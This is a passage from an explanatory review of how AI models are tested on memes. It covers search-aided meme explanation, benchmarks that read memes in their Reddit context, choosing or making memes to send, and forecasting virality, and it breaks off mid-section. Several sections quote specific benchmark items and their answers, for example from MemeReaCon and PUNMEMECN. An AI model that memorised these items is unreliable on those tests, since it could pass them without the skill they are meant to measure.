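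*LiveBrowseComp* also had six models search a fixed collection of documents from which the researchers had removed all the supporting evidence. Their average score was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. Unhelpful results apparently led them to abandon right answers. Some may have declined to answer because they found no support, which would be sensible even though it lowers the score. A meme test could include a few cases where search finds nothing useful, and record whether the model keeps a correct explanation, replaces it with a wrong one or admits that it is unsure.

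The fairest way to measure how much search helps is probably to count the memes a model can explain with search after failing several times without it. Requiring several failures would exclude most memes the model could sometimes explain without search. Using memes newer than the model's training cutoff would serve the same purpose. *LiveBrowseComp* takes a similar approach, with questions that depend on little-known facts from the 90 days before it was built. Every model scored below 2% on these questions without search.

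Scoring the stages separately also helps. MMSearch, an earlier test described in *VisSearch-Bench* (2026), has separate tasks for rewriting a query, ranking the results and summarising them, as well as one for the whole process. For memes, a tester could record whether the model found the right name, whether the right page appeared in the results, and whether the explanation used that page. Failures at the last stage may be common. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s experiments, models used supporting evidence in less than a third of the cases where their searches had found it.

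### When the search finds the answer key

A model with web access can also find the test itself. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the MemeBench team) studied this on six sets of medical questions. They distinguish search results that only point to the test, pages with the question or its source, and pages with both the question and the answer. For one older test, their main system found pages with the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. They estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

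Restricting search to a limited collection doesn't necessarily prevent leaked answers. One commercial system, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to a sample of exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles. MemeTrace has a similar overlap. The classic memes in its test and the entries in its local database both come from Know Your Meme, so the system may only have to find the entry each meme came from.

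Image search can turn a test into a lookup too. *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark* (2026) found that searching with a whole test image often returns a near-copy with its title. The result then depends mainly on whether the search engine has indexed the picture, so a correct answer shows little about the model's ability to search.

A leak is harder to define for memes than for exam questions, because a good test of search requires pages that explain things. Pages about the Yellow Wind Sage or a template's usual meaning are legitimate evidence, but a page that explains this particular hamster meme leaves the model nothing to work out. MemeBench's annotations, which are now public, contain the checklist itself.

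Testers can save a fixed collection of web pages for every model to search, block sites that host datasets, and log each query and page. They can then remove any page that contains the test meme or an explanation of it, and test the model on those memes again. A drop in the score, beyond the usual variation between runs, would show how much the model had relied on those pages. Alternatively, testers can write new captions for known templates and keep them private until the test. The model can then search for the background but has to explain the caption itself.

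## Reading a meme in the post where it appeared

A model can look up what a template usually means, but people use the same image to mean different things. To understand a particular post, a reader may need its title, the forum where it appeared and sometimes the replies.

In MemeReaCon, Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the meme about knowing a stack from a heap. On r/ProgrammerHumor, a Reddit forum for programming jokes, the post is titled "andTheyNeverBoxAndUnbox". The stack and the heap are two areas of a program's memory, and boxing wraps a simple value in an object stored on the heap. The poster is laughing at themselves for knowing such things. On r/memes, the post is titled "My mom said not to my clothes", and the poster admits to leaving clothes in an untidy pile.

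A model that gave only one explanation of this meme would get one of the posts wrong. But the posts differ in both title and forum, so a model could get both right without using the forum. Someone who had never seen the image could probably guess from the second title that the joke is about untidy clothes.

### Posts, comments and four tasks

MemeReaCon contains 1,565 posts from January 2022 to May 2025. There are 690 from the general forums r/memes and r/meme, 352 from r/ProgrammerHumor, 267 from r/RelationshipMemes and 256 from r/BritishMemes. Each post keeps its image, title, any further text and the comment with the most votes. Three of six trained doctoral students annotated each post. Models then did four tasks:

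- Text and meme. The model decides whether the text explains the meme or the meme illustrates a point that the text already makes. The two answers are almost equally common (50.9% and 49.1%).
- Comment. The model decides whether the top comment supports, denies or extends the post, and whether it is sincere. Under a meme of stereotypes titled "Northern England", one reader wrote "Definitely not just northern england". This looks like a denial, but the reader means that the stereotypes fit the rest of England too, so it counts as support.
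- Links. The model explains in three to five sentences how the text, meme and comment fit together.
- Intent. The model states in one brief sentence why the person posted the meme.

The published prompts don't name the forum, although Zhao and colleagues told their annotators to consider it. A model has to infer the forum from clues such as the title "andTheyNeverBoxAndUnbox", which runs words together as programmers do in code. On the intent task, the model also gets the top comment, so another reader's reaction may reveal the answer.

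### Results from 2025

The table gives accuracy in percent for the first two tasks and BERTScore for the other two. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how close in meaning an answer's words are to the reference's. All the models are now old.

| | Text and meme | Comment | Links | Intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, text only | 54.8 | 59.3 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 61.4 | 46.2 | 33.7 | 19.8 |
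| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 58.8 | 57.8 | 34.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.0 | 68.4 | 64.5 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 52.3 |
| People who rarely see memes | 85.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 73.7 |
| University students | 89.7 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| Annotators | 95.3 | 92.7 | 88.4 | 82.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the text-only model by 28 points on the first task, but this doesn't measure the value of seeing the image. The text-only model received GPT-4o's description of each image, and it is also a weaker model than Gemini. A better comparison would give Gemini the same descriptions in place of the images. On the comment task, the text-only model was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, so good descriptions seem to be enough for much of that task.

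The human scores matter more for a test of background knowledge. Ten adults aged 35 to 62 who rarely see memes still scored 85.2% on the first task. Zhao and colleagues see this as a strength because it suggests that the labels make sense to outsiders. The score also suggests that many posts require little specialised knowledge once a reader has the title and comment.

Memes from some forums seem to require more background knowledge. On the first task, Gemini scored about 86% on the two general forums and 88.0% on r/RelationshipMemes, but 77.8% on r/BritishMemes and 72.3% on r/ProgrammerHumor. A plausible reason for the lower scores is that Gemini lacks some knowledge of British life and programming. But each forum has different memes, and without human scores for each forum, we can't tell how much harder the programming posts are for everyone.

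### Are models really worse at intent?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can identify superficial relationships between text and image but struggle with the poster's purpose, citing Gemini's drop from 83.2% on the first task to 44.9% on intent. The second figure is a ROUGE-L score rather than a percentage of correct answers. ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that an answer and the reference share in the same order, so a correct answer in different words scores badly.

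One of their own examples shows how badly. The meme is about looking at code you wrote yesterday, and its title is "whatWasThat". The reference gives the intent as "Self-mocking the daily work of programmers." The model answered: "To humorously express the common experience of confusion when revisiting one's own code." That is close in meaning and more specific about the joke. But the answer has 13 words, the reference has six, and they share only "the" and "of". In the usual form of the measure, this gives

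ROUGE-L = 2 × 2 / (13 + 6) ≈ 0.21,

or 21%. The wrong answer "Self-mocking the daily work of teachers" would get 83%.

Comparing Gemini's scores with human scores is a fairer test of the claim, because people and models did the same tasks on the same scales. People also score lower on intent than on the first task, so part of Gemini's drop comes from the change of measure. But Gemini's score drops more than theirs. It trails the people who rarely see memes by 2.0 points on the first task and 21.4 on intent, and it trails the annotators by 12.1 points and 30.6.

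Wording could still explain some of this. Many reference intents start with stock phrases such as "Self-mocking" or "Complain about", which the annotators would naturally use again. If wording explained all of it, showing Gemini some references should have closed most of the gap. Five examples raised its intent score only from 52.3 to 56.1. Fine-tuning on 100 examples per task raised it to 59.8, still almost 14 points below the people who rarely see memes, although the same fine-tuning brought Gemini level with the students on the first task. A hundred examples may be too few to teach a style. Still, Zhao and colleagues are probably right that these models were worse at intent, though we can't tell from their scores how much worse.

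They also say that prompts for more careful reasoning help less with intent than with classification, but in their main results, Qwen2.5-Omni gained 5.9 points on intent and 4.6 on classification when it reasoned several times and combined its answers.

People could settle how large the gap is by marking a sample of the intent answers as right or wrong without knowing who wrote them. Some of the failures are real errors, not just differences in wording. In a post titled "Not All Guns Are Bad", one poster was attacking Donald Trump over an apparent change of stance on gun violence, but the model answered that the poster wanted a thoughtful discussion of gun rights.

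### Four kinds of error

Zhao and colleagues sorted the models' errors into four types. The table compares five small open models with five larger ones, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each figure is a percentage of that group's errors.

| Error | Small models | Larger models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the post's text or comment | 41.7 | 22.5 |
| Dwells on irrelevant parts of the picture | 28.4 | 24.8 |
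| Starts well, then goes wrong as the answer gets longer | 19.3 | 32.9 |
| Misses a community's references, slang or humour | 10.6 | 19.8 |

Cultural errors make up a larger share of the larger models' errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could come from attempting more complex reasoning about unfamiliar material, but the larger models also make fewer errors overall. On the first task, the small models were wrong 38% of the time on average and the larger ones 22%. If the shares in the table applied to those errors, both groups would make about four cultural errors per 100 answers, while errors from ignoring the context would fall from about 16 per 100 for the small models to five for the larger ones.

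This calculation is rough because the error types also cover the longer written answers, but it suggests that the larger models were much better at using the post and knew no more about the community. A clearer prompt might help a model that overlooks the title, but a model that doesn't know the forum's slang needs to be told what it means.

### Changing the text but keeping the answer

Zhao and colleagues chose Reddit partly because the same template can appear there in different communities. Apart from the stack-and-heap illustration, however, they report no results for one image in several contexts. They came closest when they replaced a post's text with text from another post. Gemini's ROUGE-L score on intent fell from 44.9 to 38.7, and to 36.4 when they removed the text altogether. (The table attributes these scores to Qwen2.5-VL, but the starting values are exactly Gemini's from the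 main results, so the headings are probably wrong.)

This experiment can't show whether a model adapts to a new context, because the reference answer stayed the same. If the stack-and-heap image gets the title about clothes but the reference answer still describes the post as a joke about programming, a model that ignores the title will outscore one that correctly changes its reading.

Comments can mislead a model too. In another experiment, Gemini scored 83.2 without a comment, 73.8 to 82.7 with a sincere one, and 52.0 to 61.3 with an insincere one. Zhao and colleagues label these as ROUGE-L scores for intent, but they are far above the 44.9 in the main results, so it is unclear what they measure. If the pattern is real, the models sometimes read a sarcastic reply as sincere. A tester should therefore first ask about each post without its comments.

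### Later work on context

In a June 2026 follow-up, *Beyond the Literal*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained small open models to separate what a meme shows from why somebody posted it. The model describes the meme literally, reasons about the intent, and then states it. During training, it loses reward if its final answer is too similar to its own description.

With this penalty, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 32.8 on MemeReaCon's intent task, compared with 29.5 without it. On the third of posts whose intended meaning was furthest from their literal content, it scored 31.6 with the penalty and 23.8 without. These are again ROUGE-L scores, which are a flawed measure, but it makes sense that the penalty helps most on posts where describing the picture would be the wrong answer.

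*Beyond the Literal* also lists MemeReaCon scores for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. After rounding, these scores are identical on every task to the 2025 scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the scores shouldn't count as evidence about the newer models. The scores for Qwen3-VL 8B before training likewise match those of the older Qwen2.5-VL 7B, so it is hard to say how much the whole method improved Qwen3-VL 8B.

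Stickers, the small pictures that people send in chats, raise a similar problem. *Impact of Stickers on Multimodal Sentiment and Intent in Social Media* (2024) gives the example of someone who writes "School is about to start in a few days". With one sticker this is an urgent notice, and with a happy rabbit it welcomes the new term. A third sticker looks much like the rabbit, but its words about laughing angrily turn the message into a complaint. *Read Between the Stickers* (2026) has a model check for such conflicts between the message and the sticker, and between the sticker's picture and its words. The model then reconstructs the situation in the chat before inferring the intent.

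The sticker example keeps the text fixed and varies the image. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) instead varied the conversation in a game where players describe tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes. Players settle on their own names for the figures, and the models had to work out which figure a player meant. Models reached about 80% accuracy with the earlier conversation from the same game, 30% to 50% with a conversation from a different game, and only slightly better than chance with no conversation. The models could evidently pick up a group's private names from the prompt, and the results with unrelated conversations showed that extra text alone wasn't enough to reach 80%.

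Memes are harder in one respect because a post rarely includes the exchanges in which a forum developed its conventions. A model must already know those conventions or infer them from the post's title and the forum's name.

### A test with a fixed image

Using the same image in two posts isolates the effect of context better than comparing different posts from different forums. The model has to see the same picture and recognise the same template both times. If it explains only one post correctly, the cause must be either how it handles the context or chance variation between answers.

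1. Find an image with two established uses. Words that have a special meaning in one community are a good place to look. *Semantic Variation in Online Communities of Practice* (2018) searched for such words by comparing programming and football forums with Reddit as a whole.
2. Prepare two posts that differ in one respect. To test knowledge of a community, keep the title and change only the forum. The stack-and-heap meme could appear under the title "Story of my life" in a programming forum and in one about tidying. To test the effect of the title, keep the forum and change the title.
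3. Have people from each community explain the posts. Keep the pair only if they agree about each post and the two meanings differ.
4. Ask the model what the poster meant, in a separate conversation for each post and several times. Leave out the comments.
5. Require the right answer to both posts before giving credit for the pair.

Natural pairs may be scarce. *Social Meme-ing* (2023) found that communities often prefer their own templates for the same purpose. For example, the Drake template is common in general forums, while other communities use alternatives with characters from their own culture. Testers will probably have to write some of the posts themselves, which makes the third step more important.

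Two controls would catch the most likely shortcuts. The tester can give the model each title and forum without the image. If the model still explains the joke, as it might with the title about the poster's mother and clothes, the pair is weak evidence of how the model reads the meme. The tester can also make a change that shouldn't matter, such as moving a post from r/memes to r/meme. If the model changes its explanation, it may be reacting to any difference in the prompt.

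How a model fails is also worth recording. *Chartographer* (2026) takes chart questions that a model answered correctly and checks whether, after the chart changes, the model gives the new right answer, repeats its old one or gives a different wrong one. With memes, repeating the programming explanation in the tidying forum would suggest that the model had ignored the context or knew only one use of the meme. A different wrong answer would suggest that it had noticed the change but misunderstood the new setting. Giving the model a short note on how that community uses the words would help to distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to apply it.

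The question should always be about what the poster meant. *MemeArena* (2025) also keeps the meme fixed but varies the reader. For a joke about bulimia, one imagined reader has a friend or relative with an eating disorder, and another knows nothing about the illness. These readers may react very differently, but the poster's intent is the same, so a model that gave a different intent for each reader would be wrong.

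## Choosing or making a meme to send

A model that understands a meme can still send it to the wrong person or at the wrong time. Using a meme requires knowing what it refers to, as explaining it does, but also judging the situation and the audience, including whether to send a meme at all.

Song, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm*, interviewed 21 young adults in Korea who swap memes with friends in private Instagram messages. The participants liked memes that picked up an earlier conversation, suited their tastes, or teased them within limits that both friends accepted, and disliked memes that had no apparent context, didn't suit them or went beyond those limits. One woman's friend kept sending her the same photo, and she had no idea why. A model could explain that photo perfectly and still annoy her by sending it for no clear reason.

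Most tests don't measure whether a model can decide if it should send anything at all. In MemeReaCon, somebody has already posted the meme. The usage questions in AVMeme Exam are about when people generally use a clip, and in Xie and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank task, the sentence always needs a phrase.

### Replying with a manga panel

In February 2026, *Memes-as-Replies* (Kohita and Yoshioka) introduced MAME-RE, a benchmark that tests whether models can pick a funny reply to a post. In one example, someone posts about their worn-out socks, and the reply is a manga panel in which a character asks, "You're giving up on her?" The reply jokingly treats the socks as a person.

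GPT-4.1 wrote the benchmark's 250 posts in the style of posts on X. All 400 panels come from one manga, *Give My Regards to Black Jack*. Kohita and Yoshioka paired every post with every panel and had five paid voters mark each of the 100,000 pairs as funny or not funny. A pair's score is its share of "funny" votes, and a model's score is the average pair score for the panels it chose.

The first experiment compared similarity methods with language models. The similarity methods converted posts and panels into lists of numbers and picked the panel closest to the post. The language models received all 400 panels as text in the prompt and had to name the funniest. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

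| Method | Average vote | All five voted "funny" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, speech and description | 0.325 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, speech only | 0.322 | 4.5% |
| Best text-similarity method, speech only | 0.320 | 2.4% |
| GPT-5, speech only | 0.314 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, speech and description | 0.294 | 3.3% |
| Best image-similarity method | 0.282 | 2.0% |
| Random choice | 0.255 | 1.5% |

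GPT-5's choices got about 1.6 "funny" votes out of five, compared with 1.3 for random panels. Its lead of 0.005 over text similarity is far smaller than the margin of error (±0.014 for GPT-5 and ±0.022 for text similarity). Kohita and Yoshioka argue from examples that GPT-5 still understands more. For a post about a ten-year-old pudding in the fridge, the similarity method apparently linked "fridge" with "cool", while GPT-5 chose "This is poison." But both methods picked "I only slept 2 hours" for someone who had gamed until morning, and voters found that too predictable to be funny.

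Information about the pictures was little help. The best image-similarity method scored well below the best text method. Written descriptions of the panels raised GPT-5's score slightly, but lowered GPT-5 mini's from 0.322 to 0.300 and the text-similarity method's from 0.320 to 0.285. Kohita and Yoshioka suggest that models learn to match pictures with captions that state what is visible, whereas these jokes use a picture in a way that has little to do with what it shows. They add that manga's uniform drawing style may make facial expressions hard to tell apart.

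A simpler possibility is that most of the humor is in the speech. "This is poison" is funny without the drawing. Other voters could judge the same pairs with the pictures removed. If the votes barely changed, the pictures contained little that could help a model.

### How much the voters agreed

The five voters agreed no more than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people) of −0.022. Kohita and Yoshioka argue that the votes still weren't random, because all five voters agreed on 20.4% of the pairs and four of the five agreed on another 21.8%.

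But voters who answered at random would also agree often, since "not funny" is the usual answer. The score for random choice implies that about 25.5% of all votes were "funny". If the votes were independent, the share of unanimous pairs would be

0.745<sup>5</sup> + 0.255<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.23,

or 23%, nearly all of them "not funny". The real figure is slightly lower.

The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, because the kappa and the vote shares imply that about 31% of votes were "funny". At that rate, chance would produce about 16% unanimous pairs, a little below the reported 20.4%. However, at least four voters agreed on only 42.2% of pairs, while chance would give about 55% at the 31% rate and 64% at the lower one. The unanimous pairs are therefore poor evidence of a shared sense of humour.

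The votes contain some information, because GPT-5 couldn't otherwise have beaten random choice by 0.07. A few very funny pairs among thousands of mediocre ones would hardly affect kappa.

Whether GPT-5's 5.2% hit rate shows that it finds those pairs depends on the definition of a hit, which Kohita and Yoshioka describe in two ways. They first define a hit as a panel that all five voters found funny. If voters independently found panels funny at GPT-5's average rate of 0.325, only 0.4% of panels would qualify, so 5.2% would be impressive. Later, they seem to require only four votes out of five. Chance would then produce about 4%, and the difference between that and 5.2% is within the margin of error.

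The voting conditions probably didn't help. Voters earned 10 yen per batch of 50 pairs and spent an average of three minutes on each batch, or 3.6 seconds per pair, which is little time to read a post, look at a panel and get a joke.

### Narrowing the choice

In the second experiment, the text-similarity method shortlisted panels and a language model chose among them, which worked no better than taking the method's first choice. GPT-5 scored about 0.31 however long the shortlist was, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS got worse with shortlists of 256 or more panels.

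Kohita and Yoshioka point out that a perfect chooser would have scored 0.48 with four panels and 0.55 with eight, and conclude that the models failed to spot the best ones. But much of the gap between the models and a perfect chooser could be due to lucky votes, which no model can predict. If every panel were equally funny and each vote had a 25.5% chance of being "funny", the highest-scoring of four panels would still average about 0.46, and the highest of eight about 0.54.

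The third experiment made the choice easier. In each set, one panel scored at least 0.8, half scored 0.2 or less, and any others fell in between. GPT-5 scored 0.46 with four panels, 0.41 with eight and 0.37 with twelve, close to people's scores on the same task.

If the three kinds of panel typically score 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, random choice would get roughly 0.38, 0.34 and 0.33. GPT-5 scores only 0.04 to 0.08 higher than that, and people do about the same. Most of the decline with longer lists comes from the way the sets are built, since the one funny panel makes up a smaller share of a longer list.

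Vision models also did poorly here, but they received all the panels in a single grid image, so small or crowded pictures may have contributed.

In the fourth experiment, the other panels resembled the funny one in meaning. With four panels, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.457 to 0.437 and GPT-OSS's from 0.457 to 0.385. With twelve, the drops were only 0.009 and 0.030. Kohita and Yoshioka conclude that models struggle to tell which of several similar replies is wittiest. This is plausible, since relevance can't narrow the choice when every panel is relevant. But each pair received only five votes, so some of the "unfunny" panels may have been as funny as the winner, and choosing one of those wouldn't show poor judgment of wit.

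### Choosing a pun for a chat

*PUNMEMECN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a test with much clearer answers. It uses 653 Chinese memes built on puns. One shows a sweating burger with a caption that means roughly "stuffed from eating burger". The Chinese word for "burger" sounds like the word for "full", which turns the caption into a common phrase about people who make trouble because they have nothing better to do.

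GPT-4o wrote short chats that lead up to each meme, and annotators selected and edited 2,008 of these chats. The tested model receives a chat without its last message and chooses among four memes. In the easy version, the three wrong memes are random. In the hard version, one is close to the chat in wording, one looks like the right meme, and one expresses the same type of sentiment.

The table gives accuracy in percent, hard version first. Guessing would get 25%.

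| Model | Images only | Images and caption text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38.3 / 48.3 | 45.7 / 57.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 / 43.0 | 48.5 / 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 36.2 / 48.1 | 45.9 / 56.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 29.6 / 37.8 | 47.3 / 57.4 |

Three people who answered a sample of 200 questions got 89.5% on the hard version and 96.5% on the easy one. These models, which are now old, scored far lower.

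Adding the caption as text raised Claude's score by more than 16 points, although most of the models could read the captions fairly well from the image. Misreading one character can ruin a pun. Spelling out the pronunciation generally didn't help, even though the models could identify how the characters sound. Asking GPT-4o to describe the memes and look for the pun before answering did help, but it still got complicated sound-alikes wrong.

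People did so well partly because GPT-4o wrote each chat to suit one particular meme. Real conversations aren't written that way, and even some of these chats have more than one reasonable reply. In one, two friends complain that a game update has weakened their favourite characters, and one suggests that the developers change things at random to look busy. The reply marked correct is the burger meme. Two of the wrong options are a meme about being unlucky and one about giving up, and either would be a normal reply to a friend whose favourite character had just been weakened.

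### Sending nothing

To generate Chinese chats with memes in them, Wang, Tang and Huang (2025) needed a way to decide when a meme was appropriate. In *MemeCMD*, they had a model annotate 6,023 memes with the occasions each one suits and doesn't suit, the emotion it conveys and why someone might send it.

At each turn, another model summarises the conversation. The system then scores every meme by how closely its notes match the summary, and subtracts points if the situation resembles one where the meme would be unsuitable. It sends a meme only if the score exceeds a threshold:

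threshold = 0.7 + 0.2e<sup>−k</sup>,

where k is the number of turns since the last meme. One turn after a meme the threshold is about 0.77, and after three turns it is nearly back to 0.7. If no meme scores high enough, the system sends none.

The list of unsuitable occasions is the most useful idea here. Someone who has just lost a job may be sad in much the same way as a character in a meme but not want to see it. A system that matched only the emotion could send it anyway. The threshold is cruder because it keeps the system from sending memes too often but doesn't show whether a particular moment is right.

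Wang, Tang and Huang's evaluation doesn't settle whether the system chooses good moments. GPT-4o rated the chats out of 100, and those with randomly inserted memes scored between 83 and 91. Chats with the system's own choices scored three to five points higher when they were six turns long, and less than one point higher when they were 18 turns long. Since GPT-4o rates chats with random memes so highly, its scores can't be much use for detecting unwelcome ones. The obvious next step is to stop real conversations at various points and ask the participants whether they would want a meme there.

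### Making a meme

Models can also write new memes. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) compared memes made by people, people with help from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o alone. Participants got popular templates and had four to five minutes to think of captions about work, food or sports. They then chose their three favourites for each template. GPT-4o wrote captions for the same templates and topics.

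The researchers then took 150 memes from each group. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI generates memes funnier on average, but humans are funniest*, nearly 100 other people rated samples of these memes for humour, creativity and how likely they would be to share them.

GPT-4o's memes had the highest average ratings for humor, creativity and shareability. Among the best memes, however, the funniest were made by people working alone, and the most creative and shareable by people working with GPT-4o. People who had the model's help came up with more ideas with less effort, but their memes were no better on average than those of people working alone.

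The average is more reliable than the comparison of top memes, which rests on only a few from each group. But it is a comparison with ordinary participants who had five minutes and an assigned topic, while memes that spread online have survived much tougher selection. The task also avoided much of what makes memes hard to use, because the templates were famous, the topics were general, and nobody had to fit a caption to a conversation.

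The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick commented that "the meme Turing Test has been passed". But the study didn't test whether people could tell AI-made memes from human-made ones, as Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* points out.

*From Perception to Punchline* (2025) used such a test for its own meme generator, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. On a check with known answers, Gemini correctly identified 97% of the human memes but only about 40% of the AI ones. Since it misclassified about 60% of those AI memes as human, a generator with a 60% "human" rate may be doing no better than they did. Passing as human also doesn't show that a meme is funny, since many human memes aren't.

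### Adapting a meme for another culture

Sometimes the meme already exists but the audience won't understand it. In *Beyond Translation*, Zhao, Zhang and Ignat (2026) tried to adapt 6,315 memes between China and the United States. The model LLaVA 1.6 interpreted each meme and wrote a new caption for the other culture. An image generator made a new picture, and a program combined it with the caption.

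Three people who knew both cultures rated 628 of the results from 1 to 5 on caption, picture, how well the two worked together, cultural fit and whether the original intent survived. The paper reports an average of 4.07, with memes adapted for Chinese readers scoring higher (4.48) than those adapted for Americans (3.93).

The detailed scores show the opposite. All three people rated the memes adapted for Americans higher, with an average of 4.07 compared with 3.80 in the other direction. The overall average is therefore about 3.94. The six models that also rated the memes favoured the same direction. The paper's explanations for why Chinese memes are harder to adapt may still be right, but these ratings don't support them.

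A follow-up, *TransMeme* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, August 2026), tested the same method against a new system that plans the cultural changes, writes several captions and revises weak results. Five bilingual raters gave the new system 4.12 out of 5, a single detailed prompt to a newer model 3.10, and the older method 1.81.

The older method's rating dropped from 3.94 to 1.81, which is a good reason not to compare ratings between studies. The raters and memes were different, and this time people saw the older method's memes beside better ones. Rankings within one study are more trustworthy.

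A literal translation of a meme doesn't always work. One American meme jokes about celebrating an 18th birthday at a bar where the person is already a regular, which is funny only if readers know that the legal drinking age is higher. For an American audience, the new system replaced a red envelope, a traditional Chinese gift of money, with a record of a money transfer.

When a model judge ranked the systems on 1,000 memes, the new system did not come first on 400 of them. Zheng and colleagues attribute 67.8% of those cases to weak humour, 27.0% to a mismatch between picture and text, and only 5.3% to gaps in cultural knowledge.

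Knowledge was a bigger problem earlier in the process. The system's own checks sent 125 memes back for revision, 60% of them because of a cultural mismatch. The 5.3% remained after these revisions, so a model with a simple prompt would probably make more of these mistakes.

### Scoring a model's choice

A test of how well a model uses memes should accept more than one reply. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that comparing generated humour with a reference answer is a weak measure because many different answers can be good. When the model chooses among existing memes, the tester can have people rate every option and give the model credit for choosing any that most of them would welcome.

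Five votes per option are too few to estimate how much of an audience would find it funny. If 30% of an audience would find a panel funny, a five-person sample has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. With 50 voters, it is about 6.5. Kohita and Yoshioka collected 500,000 votes, enough for 50 votes on each of 10,000 pairs. A tester could also use half of the voters to find the best option and the other half to score it, so that an option chosen partly by luck doesn't get an inflated score.

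The voters should come from the audience that would receive the meme. For a programming forum, that means programmers who use the forum, and for a private chat, it means the recipient, who knows the friendship and its running jokes. Developers should ask recipients directly, because recipients may not complain. Most of the people Song and colleagues interviewed put up with unwanted memes, and one asked how she was supposed to block a friend. A developer who counts only complaints will overestimate how welcome the assistant's memes are.

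The test also needs moments when the right choice is to send nothing, and a penalty for getting them wrong. Suppose a welcome meme earns one point, no meme earns zero, and an unwelcome meme loses c points. If p is the probability that the recipient will welcome the meme, sending it is worthwhile only when

p > c / (1 + c).

If a welcome meme earns one point and an unwelcome one loses one, the model should send a meme only when it is more than 50% sure the meme will be welcome. If an unwelcome meme loses three points, the model should be more than 75% sure. A weak joke between friends might deserve a small penalty, and a joke sent to someone who has just described a bereavement a much larger one. The tester should also report how often the model sends memes and how often they are unwelcome, because a model that never sends any will score zero without making a mistake.

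Finally, the tester can ask the model to explain the memes it had to choose from. If it misunderstands the one it sent, the problem may be missing background knowledge. If it explains them all correctly but still sends someone in mourning a joke about being unlucky, it misjudged the person.

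## Predicting what will spread

Forecasting whether a meme will go viral is harder to reduce to one person's taste than choosing a meme for a friend, because a model has to judge thousands of strangers who also influence one another. Understanding the joke and the audience should give a forecaster some advantage, but whether forecasting is a good test of background knowledge depends on how much of a meme's success comes from the meme itself.

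### What counts as success

A meme is viral if it spreads unusually widely and quickly, and researchers have to specify what they count, over what period and above what threshold. In *Dank or Not?*, Barnes, Riesenmy and colleagues (2020) count the votes on a single Reddit post. In *Dissecting the Meme Magic*, Ling, AbuHilal and colleagues (2021) count how many posts on 4chan's Politically Incorrect board contain the same image. If people reused a template thousands of times but each post got only a few votes, the template would succeed by the second measure and fail by the first.

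The popularity threshold matters just as much. *PoPreRo* (Rogoz, Nechita and Ionescu, 2024), a set of Romanian Reddit posts, labels a post popular if it gets more votes than the median of 15, so about half the posts qualify. The best model was 61.4% accurate on these posts, which is better than guessing. Barnes and colleagues call only the top 5% viral. On a set where 5% of memes are viral, a program could be 95% accurate by answering "no" every time.

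The number of votes a post gets also depends on the size of its forum. Barnes and colleagues therefore divide votes by the number of subscribers, but this can overcorrect. One of their forums had fewer than 1,000 subscribers and another had about ten million, so one vote in the first counted for at least as much as 10,000 in the second. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sounder rule, which counts a post as viral if its votes and comments put it in the top 10% of its own forum and it has a score of at least 100.

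### Precision, recall and ranking

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 memes go viral. A program that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but finds none of them. Barnes and colleagues' best model was only 66.4% accurate but much more useful. At the rates they report, it would flag about 3,450 of the 10,000 memes and find 295 of the 500 viral ones, a recall of 59.0%. Its precision, the share of flagged memes that are viral, would be 8.5%, compared with 5% for picking memes at random.

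Precision depends heavily on how common viral memes are in the test. If half of the memes were viral, a model with the same error rates would have a precision of about 64%. Barnes and colleagues got 62.7% when they balanced their data this way. A reader who saw only that figure might greatly overestimate the model's precision on a real forum.

ROC AUC and PR AUC measure how well a model ranks memes, without fixing how many it flags. ROC AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random viral meme above a random non-viral one, so guessing gets 0.5 however rare viral memes are. Barnes and colleagues' model got 0.68 on both the original and the balanced data. PR AUC is roughly the average precision as the model flags more memes. Guessing gets a PR AUC equal to the share of memes that are viral, so a score of 0.40 is far better than chance when that share is 5%.

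Someone who uses a model still has to decide how many posts to flag. When Somvanshi and colleagues' model flagged only posts to which it gave at least a 50% probability of going viral, it flagged 434 of 118,331 and was right about 307, a precision of 71% and a recall of 2.7%. With the threshold lowered to 31%, it found 53.0% of the viral posts at a precision of 31.9%. Accuracy, calculated from the published counts, fell from about 90.5% to 84.5%, which is worse than always answering "no". Most people who wanted to find viral posts would still prefer the lower threshold.

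### Watching memes for their first seven hours

The most detailed study of memes is by Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025), in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*. They followed posts in 25 meme forums from March 21 to May 31, 2025, and recorded votes, comments and reposts to other forums, at first every five minutes. They dropped posts removed by moderators or tracked for less than 24 hours. This left 46,578 memes in eight language groups, 82% of them in English.

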